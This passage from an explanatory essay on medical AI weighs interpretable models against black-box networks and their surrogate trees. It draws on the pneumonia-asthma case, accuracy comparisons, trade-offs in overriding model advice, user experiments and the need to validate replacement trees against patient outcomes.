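A readable model also helps when a doctor has information that the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, which leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know about the omission, which they would see if they could read the model.

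In the example of the lost blood samples, pain and an epidural explained the patient's fast breathing and low blood pressure. If a tree using those two measurements were the model itself, the doctor would know that the warning was based only on them and could discount it. With a surrogate tree, she would have to consider that the network might have used information the tree left out.

Complicated models also give staff more chances to enter wrong data. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff have a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which had similar prediction error rates on data from one Florida county. With three inputs, only about 3% of forms would contain a mistake. Hospital software usually collects its inputs automatically,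 but a slipped sensor can also produce wrong data.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The standard medical example of a readable model exposing a fault comes from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.

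A less accurate system that learned readable rules surprised the researchers with one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

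The researchers were confident that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more aggressive care and therefore look safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead of the networks. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

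Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on records from the same project. The model has 46 single-feature graphs and ten plots for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can remove the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

This supports using readable models, but it doesn't show that a hospital has to replace a black box to find its faults. The rule-based system exposed the problem even though it was neither a replacement for the networks nor a surrogate of them. A surrogate might have done so too, as the diabetes tree did for three physicians. Readability didn't stop any model from learning the pattern, and someone still had to notice the rule and know how hospitals treat asthma.

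Replacing the network with the tree makes a fault easier to repair, because deleting a bad branch then corrects the predictions rather than only changing the explanation of them.

Correcting the asthma weight would probably lower the model's measured accuracy, because the patients with asthma in those records did survive more often. The lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the unrepaired model as good for a health insurer but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what will happen without that care.

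### The argument for keeping the complex model

A more accurate model can save lives. Suppose a network catches 85 of every 100 patients who are about to deteriorate, and a readable model catches 80 with the same number of false alarms. A hospital with 1,000 such patients a year would miss 50 more of them if it switched to the readable model.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, supports keeping the network and accepting an imperfect account of how it works. It argues that approximations can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The general point seems right, since doctors already use simplified accounts of many things. The claim about accuracy is harder to support, because nobody has properly tested it for tree surrogates,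 and other kinds of explanation often just made advice more persuasive, whether or not it was correct.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations more cautiously. They argue that explanations of individual predictions are more useful for health records than for images, because a body mass index or glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it makes sense as a reason. They also suggest that developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. But they recommend a simple, readable model whenever possible, so they disagree with Rudin mainly about how often such a model is possible.

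Some critics have called the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice" because it may sacrifice accuracy. Hatherley and co-authors defend interpretability against this charge. A less accurate model could still lead to better care if doctors used it better, and simple arithmetic gives the improvement needed to offset the lost accuracy.

Suppose a black box gives the right yes-or-no advice for 85% of patients and a readable model does so for 82%. With either model, doctors accept 90% of the right advice and override 20% of the wrong advice. They make the right decision for

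0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 79.5%

of patients with the black box and 77.4% with the readable model. To close the gap, the readable model would have to help them override about 32% of its wrong advice instead of 20%. The choice therefore depends on how large the accuracy gap really is, and on whether people override readable models more wisely.

### The argument for relying on tested performance

A third group of writers thinks that neither a surrogate nor a readable model should be the main basis for trust. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody fully understood. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, his examples include aspirin and lithium, which doctors used for years without knowing how they worked. Other treatments had convincing theories behind them but did not work. *Putting explainable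 AI in context* quotes London's conclusion that, where causal knowledge is patchy, "careful empirical validation" matters most.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021. According to *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, a 2026 review, they warned that explanations can create unwarranted confidence and argued that hospitals should judge black boxes mainly by rigorous prospective testing. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi's group accepted that explanations could help people understand a model in general, but not that they could help with an individual patient. That view would allow experts to read a global tree before a hospital adopts a model, but would not support showing a tree with each alarm.

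Ghassemi also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on deep networks and language models. It proposes that qualified experts test and certify a system's predictions instead of trying to explain them afterwards. A European transplant society takes a related position in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. The society wants developers to report performance for relevant patient groups, and says that real-world evidence of better outcomes or decisions would be the most convincing basis for trust.

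The comparison with drugs is useful, but it sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. An AUC on stored records does not measure how using the model affects patients, and the asthma pattern would have raised the AUC. To meet that standard, a hospital would have to compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors did not. A model's inputs can also change meaning when staff record things differently, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same across hospitals.

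Many medical models haven't passed much easier tests. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI for spasticity, a muscle disorder common after stroke. None had tested its model on patients from an outside source, and all were at high risk of bias. This is only one small field, but it shows that a model can be called "validated" without such a test.

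Validation also leaves some needs unmet. *Machine learning in medicine* points out that evidence alone may not persuade clinicians to adopt a new kind of tool. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources, fair procedure requires explanations as well as accuracy. A patient passed over for an organ may reasonably want to know why, even if the system is right on average.

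In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares explaining a model after the fact, trusting it because it has proven reliable, and designing it to be readable, and finds readable design the most promising. The three approaches can be combined, and Cinà and colleagues reject the idea that hospitals must choose between testing a model and explaining it. Blackman's 2025 review of the wider debate found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. The case against autonomous black boxes would not apply to a ward alarm that a doctor can override.

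### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

The table compares AUCs from studies of tabular clinical data. The diabetes figures come from Bastani and colleagues, and the 16-dataset average comes from Tanna and colleagues.

| Prediction | Complex model | Readable model other than a tree | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (2015) | 0.849 (boosted trees) | 0.858 (additive model) | — |
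| Readmission within 30 days (2015) | 0.784 (boosted trees) | 0.783 (additive model) | — |
| Diabetes | 0.84 (random forest) | 0.80 (rule list) | 0.70 |
| Inflamed fatty liver (2025) | 0.73 (boosted trees) | 0.69 (logistic regression) | 0.64 |
| Average of 16 health datasets (2026) | 0.870 (foundation model) | 0.857 (logistic regression) | — |

Readable formulas, curves and rules scored between 0.04 lower and 0.01 higher than the complex models. Single trees scored 0.09 and 0.14 lower in the two studies that included them. Rudin's claim therefore looks fairly strong for readable models in general, but much weaker for the single trees that developers usually offer clinicians.

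These comparisons are limited because the 2015 models are old and an additive model with 56 graphs takes far longer to read than a tree with three questions. Logistic regression also doesn't always come close. In the 1990s pneumonia project, it was 0.09 behind the networks on one dataset but only about 0.02 behind on another. A hospital therefore has to compare the models on its own data.

Rudin blames some of the poor results of trees on the usual methods for building them. These choose one question at a time and never reconsider the whole tree, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do. The alternative is to search for the tree f that minimises

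(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × size(f).

With λ = 0.01, the search adds another leaf only if the leaf lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best tree is computationally hard, although a similar search for the best rule list took under a minute on the Florida data. The results in the table can't show how much of the gap better trees would close in hospitals.

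A readable model may also help developers improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Comparing AUCs on a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images. Trees don't suit pixels, so a readable replacement would need another form, such as a model that compares a scan with similar past cases. Rudin maintains that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, which is a weaker claim than saying a short set of rules could replace those models.

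Text falls in between. The electrical grid data included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models for that data were small ones built on meaningful features. A hospital could similarly extract facts from doctors' notes and give them to a readable model. But if a language model extracted the facts, that step would still be a black box, and the tree would show only what happened afterwards.

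Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could ask for these figures before buying a predictor. If the seller has tried only a single tree, the hospital should also ask for results from logistic regression and an additive model.

### Do people override a readable model more wisely?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight features, and everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions.

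The formula on the screen was the model itself, so the study tested a perfectly faithful explanation. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. In the first experiment, they were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though most people would have done better by copying it.

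The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model was bound to overprice because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who saw the formula no longer did worse, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layout. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants shown the formula again did worse when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked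 what was strange about the apartment.

A doctor might do better, because she knows far more about patients than most people know about property, and a short tree involves less arithmetic than a formula. But the experiments don't support the idea that a readable model alone will improve overrides by the 12 percentage points needed in the earlier example. They suggest that hospitals should ask for the doctor's own estimate first and flag unusual cases, though software can only flag what staff have recorded.

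### Practitioners who rated a tree and a forest alike

The closest study with clinicians, *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025), compared a single tree with a random forest. Both were trained on 684 biopsy-confirmed diagnoses to predict an inflamed form of fatty liver disease. Eleven medical practitioners, mostly gastroenterologists, then rated predictions shown with explanations for up to four patients each.

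Both explanations included a short text and a plot of how much each feature contributed. The text for the forest listed the important features and their values. The text for the tree also gave the cut-offs on the patient's path through the tree, such as a blood-sugar measure "greater than 4% and less than 7%". Practitioners rated whether the explanation made medical sense, was easy to understand, increased their trust, helped them check the prediction, and would be worth considering for real patients.

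The ratings didn't differ significantly on any of the five questions. Nobody commented on the tree's cut-offs, although many made little medical sense. Babakov and colleagues conclude that practitioners looked mainly at which features the text named, and that developers should therefore use the more accurate forest.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study had only 10 sets of ratings for the tree and 14 for the forest, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The tree was also up to ten questions deep, and practitioners saw it through much the same plot and text as the forest, so they never saw a small tree they could follow from top to bottom.

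The study can't show whether a readable model helps doctors decide when to override it, because the researchers chose only patients for whom both models were right. They left out wrong predictions, which are when a doctor most needs help, because they reasoned that experts would probably recognise the errors and mark down the explanations.

The choice between the forest and the tree was not very important because neither predicted well. Calling everyone positive would have been right about 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the forest and 68% for the tree.

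### A replacement tree needs its own validation

Once a tree replaces the network, its fidelity to the network no longer shows whether it is safe to use. Suppose a network wrongly classifies 70 of 1,000 pneumonia patients as low risk because they have asthma. A tree that copies the network perfectly repeats all 70 mistakes and has a fidelity of 100%. If a doctor corrects the tree to send those patients to hospital, its fidelity falls to 93%, even though it is now safer.

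A hospital should test the tree against patient outcomes, using records from outside its training data and preferably from a later period. The test should check whether the tree's risk estimates are accurate as well as whether it ranks patients correctly. About 20% of the patients in a leaf labelled "20% risk" should deteriorate. The hospital should also report results separately for groups such as older patients, because a small tree has room for few leaves specific to any one group.

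Even outcomes can mislead when treatment has affected them. In the pneumonia records, most of the patients with asthma survived, so the corrected tree would look worse than the faulty one. Clinicians would have to look for such cases before the test, and a trial would then have to compare decisions made with and without the tree.

The test should include a readable model trained directly on outcomes. Distillation can produce a better model than direct training, as it seemed to for the children in intensive care, but those accurate mimics were too large to read. If a short distilled tree predicts no better than logistic regression or an ordinary short tree, the hospital gains nothing by training the network first.
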